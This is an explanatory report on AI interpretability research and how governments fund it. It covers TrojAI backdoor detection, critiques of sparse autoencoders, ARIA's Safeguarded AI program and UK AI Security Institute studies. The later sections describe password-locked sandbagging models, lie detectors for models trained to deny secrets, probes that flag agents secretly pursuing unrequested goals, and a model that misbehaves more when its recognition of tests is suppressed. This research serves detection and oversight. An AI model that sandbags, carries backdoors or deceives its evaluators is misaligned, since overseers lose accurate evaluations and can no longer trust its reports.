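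Probes did better. The team trained them on 40 language models to recognize when a backdoor was active. Across backdoors, the best probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Performance usually leveled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so the signal appears early in the model.

Some probes did well even on the model's input, before any processing, probably because they detected the trigger's last word. As a control, the researchers added that word to the clean texts. Those input probes then did no better than chance, but probes in later layers still worked, so the later probes had evidently detected more than a single word.

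The probes scored a nearly perfect 0.998 for backdoors whose response was meant to follow the trigger immediately, and averaged 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. A bigger limitation is that the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train each probe, so the method can't search an unfamiliar model for an unknown backdoor. An operator who had already recovered a trigger could use a probe to watch for it.

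The same team tried to make recovered triggers easier for people to recognize. Trigger inversion often produces a patch of colored noise. Their tool, FEUD, generates a description of the patch and uses an image generator to redraw it as something more natural. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so a convincing picture of the wrong thing earned no credit. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognized a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognized wood grain, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. FEUD came second overall.

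### What TrojAI added

Reese, the program manager, told SIGNAL Media that the program had produced more than 150 publications and that its data had become something of a standard in research on such attacks. He cited Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI but used its models to develop a defense for game-playing AI. He hoped the detectors would lead to an "antivirus" for AI models, or to an independent laboratory that certifies models before governments buy them. However, according to the final report, fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had wanted.

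Some of this work would have happened without TrojAI. Academics had published backdoor attacks and the first trigger inversion methods before the program began, and in 2022 a separate competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, supplied 1,000 labeled models for four image tasks. IARPA's clearest contribution was the scale and range of its tests, which covered more than 19,000 models for tasks as different as reading network traffic and answering questions. It also paid examiners to keep studying the detectors after the leaderboard had a winner, and in doing so they found that detectors with perfect scores could fail on weaker backdoors.

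## Sparse autoencoders and the company laboratories

The sparse autoencoders that Carnegie Mellon's examiners tried on a backdoored model came from research that companies, universities and independent researchers did without a government program. From 2023 to early 2025, sparse autoencoders were among the methods in mechanistic interpretability that attracted the most effort. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied them to increasingly large models, and their scores kept improving. When researchers then compared them with simpler methods, sparse autoencoders usually performed worse.

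### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. Sparse autoencoders rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that this list is the sum of a few active features, and that the model has far more possible features than the list has numbers. The three-neuron code for cats, chairs and bread works the same way.

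The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder converts the list, *x*, into a strength for each feature, and most strengths are zero. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to make a copy of the list, *x̂*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training tries to make as small as possible on average:

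loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, where *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the strengths of the *m* features and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, *x* = (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. An autoencoder could use one feature for each number, with strengths 3 and 4. The copy would be exact, and the loss would be 0.1 × (3 + 4), or 0.7. It could also make an exact copy with a single feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and has strength 5, for a loss of 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. If activity in this direction is common, training will favor the single feature. Turning every feature off would avoid the penalty but leave an error of 3² + 4², or 25.

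The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hoped that features learned this way would match the concepts a model uses, and they had two main ways to check progress. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in a model's activity the copy reproduces. It is 0 if the copy is always the average and 1 if the copy is perfect. For an automatic interpretability score, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature, and then a language model uses that description to predict where else the feature is active. The score measures how accurate those predictions are.

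### From a small model to Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Anthropic instead trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and found features for DNA sequences and legal language, among others. Another group published similar results that autumn. *Towards Monosemanticity* described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science".

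The engineering went well. In May 2024 Anthropic reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary from the time, describes millions of concepts, including one for the bridge. OpenAI scaled the method to GPT-4 in June. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals and released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of them for its open Gemma 2 models. Researchers published eight versions of the design between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones copied a model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features.

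### Comparisons with simpler methods

If features correspond to concepts, strengthening a feature should make a model write about its concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of steering with 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of the autoencoders' features, which should have helped the autoencoders.

The researchers added a feature's direction to a model's activity while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so 2, 2 and 1 points gave a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them gave a score of zero. An answer that repeated "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignored the instruction would therefore score zero.

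A second test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text. The table shows average results for both models.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
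| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest internal methods, takes the average activity on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. It beat the autoencoders on both tests, but a plain request in the prompt steered the models far better than either method.

The comparison was somewhat unfair, because most of the other methods learned from 144 labeled examples of each concept and the autoencoders had none. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose the best feature, detection improved to about the level of counting words, but steering did not improve. They also blamed some of the failure on the automatic labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation. It used a supervised method to choose and label features, which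 brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score. Bad labels therefore explain much of the gap, though LoRA scored well below prompting.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in a layer and can learn an accidental pattern. The other kind uses only a few meaningful features. The researchers expected the second kind to do better when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, so they tested both under these conditions.

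The autoencoder probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets. One feature shows why they did badly on unfamiliar texts. It responded to the English words "living room" more than to the idea of a living room, so it detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test into French.

Several results looked good at first. Autoencoder probes that used every word of a text beat ordinary probes, which used only the last word, on 19.6% of the datasets tested. After the researchers gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement, that share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the researchers write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" until they looked for strong baselines.

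DeepMind's team reached a similar result on a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of about 0.999. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features worked on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

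The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this flaw before the comparison, and the fix helped the ordinary probe as well. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to find similar flaws in their own datasets.

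After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought probing was the wrong test. He argued that even if autoencoders split a model's activity perfectly into concepts, probes limited to a few of those concepts might not handle new data much better than ordinary probes. He expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted behavior. For instance, it is hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that gives the right answer from one that gives the answer its user believes.

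Marks has a point about probing, but DeepMind's team relied on other evidence too. Attempts to use autoencoders for steering and for removing dangerous knowledge had also failed, and most of the successes involved narrow tasks. If autoencoders were a large step forward, they should have outperformed other methods on an important task by then.

### Good scores from random networks

The comparisons with baselines show that the features were less useful than people had hoped. Other experiments suggest that the usual scores could not be used to tell good features from bad ones.

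In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. The random networks had learned no concepts, but in many settings their features received interpretability scores close to those from the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word.

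A random network still receives real text, which has its own patterns. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few specific words, and a feature that fires on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. The autoencoders had therefore captured a real difference, but the average score did not reflect it. Adebayo and colleagues had used the same kind of test on saliency maps seven years earlier.

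Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained the autoencoders on those lists. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it, including the rare concepts that a safety examiner might care about most.

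*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these results among a wider set of statistical mistakes. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the large number of spots measured, found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. If researchers test 1,000 spots and accept any result with a 5% probability of arising by chance, they should expect about 50 false discoveries.

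The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, using randomly set parameters. The researchers ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through it and searched its activity for signs of whether each review was positive. They found many apparent correlations, and a probe predicted the answer better than chance. The standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still carries information about the words it receives, even though it has learned nothing about opinions.

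Interventions can mislead too. A network may have two pathways that can each produce the same answer. If a researcher deletes one, the other still produces the answer, so the researcher may conclude that the deleted pathway did nothing. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same experiments. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomized version of the network and reporting how much stronger the result is on the real one.

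### If a program had set these milestones

Suppose a government had started a program on sparse autoencoders in late 2023 and hired several teams. The manager needed milestones and chose the field's usual measures. By the end of the second year, an autoencoder had to explain 70% of the variance in a model's activity and have an average interpretability score of 0.85.

Even autoencoders with some random parts would have met both milestones. Korznikov and colleagues compared such autoencoders with fully trained ones on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In one partly random version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The partly random autoencoders explained up to 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained ones, and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90.

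The program could have reported success while its method steered the model less effectively than prompting. In the AxBench tests of the same model, ordinary autoencoders had an average steering score of 0.16, compared with 0.71 for prompting.

A team that wanted to exploit the milestones could do even better with an autoencoder that Smith and colleagues describe, in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words and the rest copy the layer's activity. Suppose the layer has 2,000 numbers and the autoencoder has 100,000 features. If the 98,000 word-pair features score 1 and the 2,000 copying features score 0, the average score is 0.98 and the copy is perfect. But the copying features are active almost all the time, so nearly everything the autoencoder does is unexplained. A limit on the number of active features would rule out this design, but not the partly random autoencoders,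 which had such a limit.

Aiming for better reconstruction could have misled honest teams too. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from older to newer ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. A yearly leaderboard for reconstruction would have shown steady gains, like those in DARPA's speech evaluations. But a lower word error rate means a better transcript, while better reconstruction helps only if the features are useful.

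The manager could have chosen better milestones in 2023. Prompting, ordinary probes and randomized networks were available and easy to test. A good milestone would have required an autoencoder to beat prompting and ordinary probes on a useful task with new data, and to score clearly higher on a trained network than on a randomized one.

Such a rule could also end promising work too early. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and Jørgensen and Hansen later fixed part of the steering problem with better labels. A manager could require teams to report the comparison every year but wait before making funding depend on it. Even if the method lost, the comparison would have shown sponsors how much it still had to improve.

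### Tracing circuits and auditing models

Features can be useful for forming hypotheses even if they make poor classifiers. In circuit tracing, researchers follow how some parts of a model activate others as it produces an answer. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a trace might lead from a feature for Dallas to one for Texas and then to the answer "Austin". Researchers can then replace the Texas feature with one for California and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". This is a better test than checking whether a feature's label is plausible, because the predicted change might not occur.

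Anthropic traces circuits with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate a model's computations across several layers. In the exchange with Marks, a member of DeepMind's team praised Anthropic for improving the tools and for accepting that people may have to correct a trace by hand. But the researcher was unsure whether such traces lead to better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's answers, which require fewer resources and work on models whose internals are unavailable.

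Companies also examine a model's internal activity before they release it. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognizing a test, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. If a model recognizes tests, reading its answers alone would be a poor substitute for examining its internal activity. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful for roughly this kind of problem.

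Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record in audits, however. Marks says that in an auditing game, where teams looked for a hidden flaw planted in a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline to compare sparse autoencoders against. An outside auditor might not have the training data, so methods that examine a model's internals could still be useful to a regulator even if the company has an easier way to find flaws.

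### The return to neurons

In the fall of 2026, several researchers questioned the assumption that had made sparse autoencoders seem necessary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence about neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model in which one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, which Cammarata blames on the model's design and weak tools. After later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. By the essay's estimate, about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

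*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested how many neurons a language model needs at once. For each word, the researchers kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model they tested and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also compared neurons with random directions, a kind of control that much of the earlier work on autoencoders lacked.

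That figure came from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. Reading those neurons is therefore more work in a larger model, even if each one is clear.

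Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, reached conclusions similar to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about the Gospels. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron pushed the model toward the word "John" both times, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author was John. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

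Whether the John neuron has one meaning depends on the purpose. One meaning is enough to explain why the model wrote "John". But an operator who used the neuron to detect questions about password cracking would get false alarms from questions about the Bible.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with other tools, as critics of sparse autoencoders had asked. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in retrained models, and they helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested had hidden dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. These results are useful, and neurons need no extra training or labeled examples.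 But researchers had altered the retrained models on purpose, so hidden behavior that arises by accident may be harder to find.

Arora and colleagues, whose January 2026 comparison of neurons with autoencoders had supported the same conclusion, also used neurons to trace circuits. If these results hold up, the field spent much of three years building a second network to interpret models that people could have studied directly. Some of the effort was still useful, since researchers also label neurons with the automatic methods developed for features.

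### Who corrected the mistake

DeepMind's team changed its priorities about a year and a half after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published. A government program could hardly have moved faster, since the first phase of DARPA's Explainable AI program alone took that long. A program manager could have redirected the teams, but only after noticing the problem, which would not have been visible from the usual milestones.

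University researchers also contributed to the correction. Wu and colleagues worked mainly at Stanford, with grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Heap and colleagues were at the University of Bristol. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and did their study in a mentorship program, with Neel Nanda as senior author. Nanda also worked on DeepMind's study. An NSF fellowship supported Engels, so an ordinary public grant helped pay for one of the most important negative results.

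A government program to develop sparse autoencoders would have added little, because three companies were already scaling the method and several groups were proposing new designs. Comparing the method with baselines cost less, but nobody did so on a large scale until 2025. A program that had paid for these tests in early 2024 might have saved the field a year, but it would have needed a manager willing to spend public money looking for faults in the most exciting method of the time.

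The outside researchers also depended on what companies chose to release. They tested open models, mostly with autoencoders published by DeepMind and others. Wu and colleagues stopped at the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model because DeepMind had not released the list of concepts for the 27-billion-parameter version. The outside researchers could not run the same tests on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, the models behind the most impressive claims.

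Outsiders cannot check some company results. Anthropic reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage and suspected that Anthropic's single dataset, which they could not access, might be one of the rare favorable cases. DeepMind's negative study also used a private set of conversations in its test data. The work on neurons has the same limitation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's techniques work on company models whose designs are secret.

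## Britain's two approaches: ARIA and the AI Security Institute

The British government pays for research on trustworthy AI in two ways. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model, put £59 million behind one program director's theory. The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, some of whom do interpretability research, and also gives grants to outsiders. ARIA's program doesn't do interpretability research and tries to make it unnecessary for some uses of AI.

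### Proof instead of inspection

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), starts from the limits of testing. Examiners can show that a model is unsafe by getting a dangerous answer from it, but they learn little if they fail to get one, because users will write prompts that no examiner tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of safety in every plausible situation, not just a sample.

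A simple example shows how mathematics can provide one. Suppose a heating controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute, while drafts add or remove up to 1 degree. If *e* is the error now and *d* is the effect of drafts, the error a minute later is

*e*′ = ½*e* + *d*.

If *e* is between −2 and 2 degrees, *e*′ must be too, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. The error will therefore never exceed 2 degrees. This argument covers infinitely many temperatures and sequences of drafts. If the controller is a neural network, the hard part is proving that it always halves the error.

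Dalrymple wanted AI to do most of this work. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the controller's surroundings and a safety requirement, such as a limit on the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Other AI systems would train the controller and search for a proof that it met the requirement. A simple program would then check the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

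The system that searches for the proof can be a black box, because a wrong proof fails the check. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found them. Although Dalrymple did not criticize interpretability by name, under this plan people would trust a controller because they had audited the mathematical model and checked the proof, without needing to know what its neurons do.

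The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model. If someone opens a window and a draft that the model omits adds 3 degrees, the error can reach 4. Dalrymple therefore looked for applications that scientists already understood and could predict, such as power grids and supply chains. Nobody has a comparable model of a conversation, so the method can't show that a general chatbot is honest.

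Dalrymple responded by offering an alternative to unrestricted AI. He argued that rival countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if the technology could be ready within 15 years and provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

### Three objections and the money to answer them

Dalrymple organized the program around three objections:

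1. Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Teams would answer this by building languages and software for writing mathematical models and checking proofs.
2. AI that provably meets a specification could not compete with ordinary AI. A machine learning team would train a controller that had proven safety limits and still outperformed uncertified ones in simulation.
3. Nobody would use such a system. Application teams would get an organization to run one in practice.

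This defined the problem more clearly than DARPA's Explainable AI program did, because each objection came with a demonstration that would refute it.

ARIA funded many teams where nobody knew the best approach. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, an early funding notice, offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory work and expected 10 to 16 awards. Application teams also started small. One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

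For machine learning, ARIA instead set aside £18 million, almost a third of the program's money, and planned to give it to a single British institution. The winner would need excellent computer security and a board to decide what it could publish, and much of its research would be secret by default.

### A change of direction

ARIA's funding call (2025) set a deadline of October 1, 2025 for the main machine learning award. Around that time, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably choose no one. For a year, each leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), an interview, he recalls the agency's chief technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call, and ARIA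 moved the £18 million to software tools.

The decision concerned additionality, which ARIA looks for in every program. Few grant agencies could have acted so quickly. ARIA lost relatively little because it had not yet made the award, though teams that had prepared proposals saw their work wasted. But the decision relied on Dalrymple's new forecast of AI progress, and his previous forecast had just proved wrong.

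ARIA also changed the program's applications, canceling a second phase of projects on systems such as power grids and choosing cybersecurity as its main focus. The agency explains on its *Safeguarded AI* program page that rapid progress had disproved one of its hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Gatekeepers were meant to give people safer access to powerful AI, but they would reduce the risk much less if people already had direct access.

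Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, replaced him as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She wants AI agents to produce software along with proofs that it works correctly, so that critical systems are harder to attack. An earlier DARPA program, HACMS, had shown that software with such proofs could withstand expert attackers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the work of writing proofs grew too quickly as systems got larger, and Ammann hopes AI can do most of it.

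The program's history shows a benefit and a risk of relying on one director's thesis. Dalrymple stated his assumptions clearly enough for ARIA to recognize when some failed, and ARIA said so publicly. But the machine learning and application plans both depended on forecasts about commercial AI, and both needed replacing within about two years. A panel of experts might have made the same mistakes, but a program that backed several competing theses would have had less to replace.

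Freedom to change course can also make a program harder to judge. In 2024 Dalrymple promised to demonstrate AI improving on existing operations in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. In 2026 Ammann defined success as "credible proof points" and expected the most important applications to come after the program ended. The new goal may be wiser, but it is easier to claim to have met. ARIA has kept both versions of the thesis public, so an evaluator can at least compare the results with the original promises.

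### Models that hide their abilities

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers can start a study without writing a grant proposal or waiting for a program manager to choose them. They also don't risk losing a contract if they report that a method failed. They reported such a failure in their largest published test of interpretability methods.

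*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether examiners can catch a model sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Companies often test a model's dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards it needs, so a sandbagging model could receive too few safeguards. The institute ran the exercise with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group.

One team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at full ability, but the team gave two of them odd behaviors to mislead the examiners. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the models that were hiding abilities, without knowing how many there were. The first team knew the correct answers because it had trained the models. Unlike in IARPA's backdoor program, people examined the models instead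 of submitting automatic detectors.

Cedar was especially hard to catch because it imitated a much smaller model. In one test, it counted 8 musical instruments in a list, but with the password it gave the correct answer, 11. The mistake looked like a weak model's error rather than a deliberate one.

The examiners classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half. They suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact sandbagging. They were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, although it was a small, ordinary model with extra layers that did nothing.

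The examiners had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts to see whether scores rose. They also had probes trained to detect deception, which correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks. But the probes gave no useful signal for Oak, and they raised false alarms when a model used double negatives, one of the habits added to mislead them. The examiners could not tell which alarms were real, so they mostly ignored the probes.

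The examiners then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They trained a model on one correct solution from a test and checked whether its score on the whole test rose sharply. This exposed Cedar and helped clear one honest model. The examiners ran out of time before they could try it on Oak's hidden ability, and they finished with two correct answers out of five. The researchers later found that it would have worked on Oak too. However, the method raised one honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, so a large improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

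In this exercise, probes gave better evidence than reading answers, but retraining was more useful than either. Retraining requires access to a model's weights but no understanding of what they do. The main exercise had only two sandbaggers and one team of examiners, so the results can't provide reliable error rates.

### Lie detectors

Detecting lies in a language model is difficult to study because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without believing it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found little evidence that most earlier test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

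The three researchers, all at the institute, trained 13 models to act on a secret and deny it when asked. Some had learned that the user was a woman. When one of these translated a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but it denied knowing the user's gender when the user asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues scored each detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest statements it correctly identified as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, the two kinds of probe they tested had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81. On the models trained to keep secrets, the medians fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A language model that read the tested models' written reasoning scored 0.82.

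This comparison was unfair to the probes. To make sure the models were lying, the researchers kept only cases in which the written reasoning showed the secret belief, which made the reader's job easier. The probes also contained more information than their scores suggest. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, but the researchers had set the alarm threshold using ordinary conversations, and it did not suit these models.

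The institute also checked other researchers' work. In an influential earlier study, a probe had caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a problem in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

The best evidence that this research was useful came from outside the institute. Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) tested new probes on seven of the institute's models and one of their own. They had trained the probes on about 163,000 labeled conversations, and their best designs read many words and several layers at once. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models.

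A much simpler method did as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, and did not require access to the model's internal activity. Probes had a clearer advantage on another task, detecting AI agents that secretly pursued a goal the user had not requested. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 and cost far less to run than the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions, which reached 0.977.

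It is still unclear whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which has two coauthors from the institute, found that a single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception could raise it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They recommend that organizations build a probe for the kind of deception that worries them most.

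### The Alignment Project

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI follow human intentions and stay under human control. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, and it awarded its first 60 grants to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

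AISI's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes how the institute chose among more than 800 applications. Staff picked 101 and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a board then assessed the full proposals. Staff shape the proposals, as DARPA's managers do, but as with ordinary grants, no single official chooses the winners and the projects do not have to face a common test.

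Interpretability is one of the fund's research areas. AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether every lie depends on a common mechanism inside a model, and whether lie detectors stop working if developers train models against them. It also asks whether researchers could change a model's belief that it is being tested, and whether they could get the benefits of sparse autoencoders at a fraction of the cost.

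These are good questions, but the institute has mostly publicized projects on other subjects. Its announcement features three: an AI system designed to reason in ways that people can inspect, an economic study of rules and incentives for AI, and a more predictable way to train models. A group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) in Germany lists "Accessing Internal Mechanisms" as one of six research areas for its grant. The group plans to develop ways to counteract a model's awareness that it is being tested.

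The fund's future is uncertain. The February announcement promised another round of applications in summer 2026, but AISI later wrote on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

### How the two approaches compare

ARIA was faster at stopping work because Dalrymple and two executives could cancel an £18 million award in a couple of conversations. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to make its first grants, which is reasonable for a fund that received 800 applications. The institute's own researchers don't have to wait for grants, but their work depends on the government's priorities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an outside assessment, reports that the institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months as its focus moved from AI safety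 in general toward national security.

The institute has more technical judgment to draw on than ARIA. Its staff build probes themselves, so they can recognize a weak baseline or a badly chosen threshold in someone else's proposal. ARIA relies more heavily on its director, although much of the program's knowledge remained when Dalrymple stepped down because Ammann had long been involved.

But researchers who work in the same laboratory may also evaluate their own work. In the lie detection study, Cooney built both the test models and the detectors, whereas IARPA gave these jobs to different organizations. The sandbagging exercise was better protected against this problem because the examiners did not know how the other team had prepared the models, and a referee enforced the rules.

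The institute has what it calls priority access to leading models, but companies give this access voluntarily, and as of early 2026 no British law required them to submit models for evaluation. The institute's sandbagging and lie detection studies used models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so a well-funded university could have done the same experiments. The institute would contribute more than a university could if it were able to look inside company models and publish what it found. ARIA's new plan depends less on such access because its tools check the software an AI model produces, not the model itself.

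Neither approach is fully independent of AI companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that one of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Company support lets the fund pay for more research but makes it an awkward sponsor for tests of those companies' claims. The institute could run these tests with its own staff if the companies let it. ARIA, which also contributes to the Alignment Project, has less reason to avoid offending AI companies, but it hopes they will use its free tools to train their next models.

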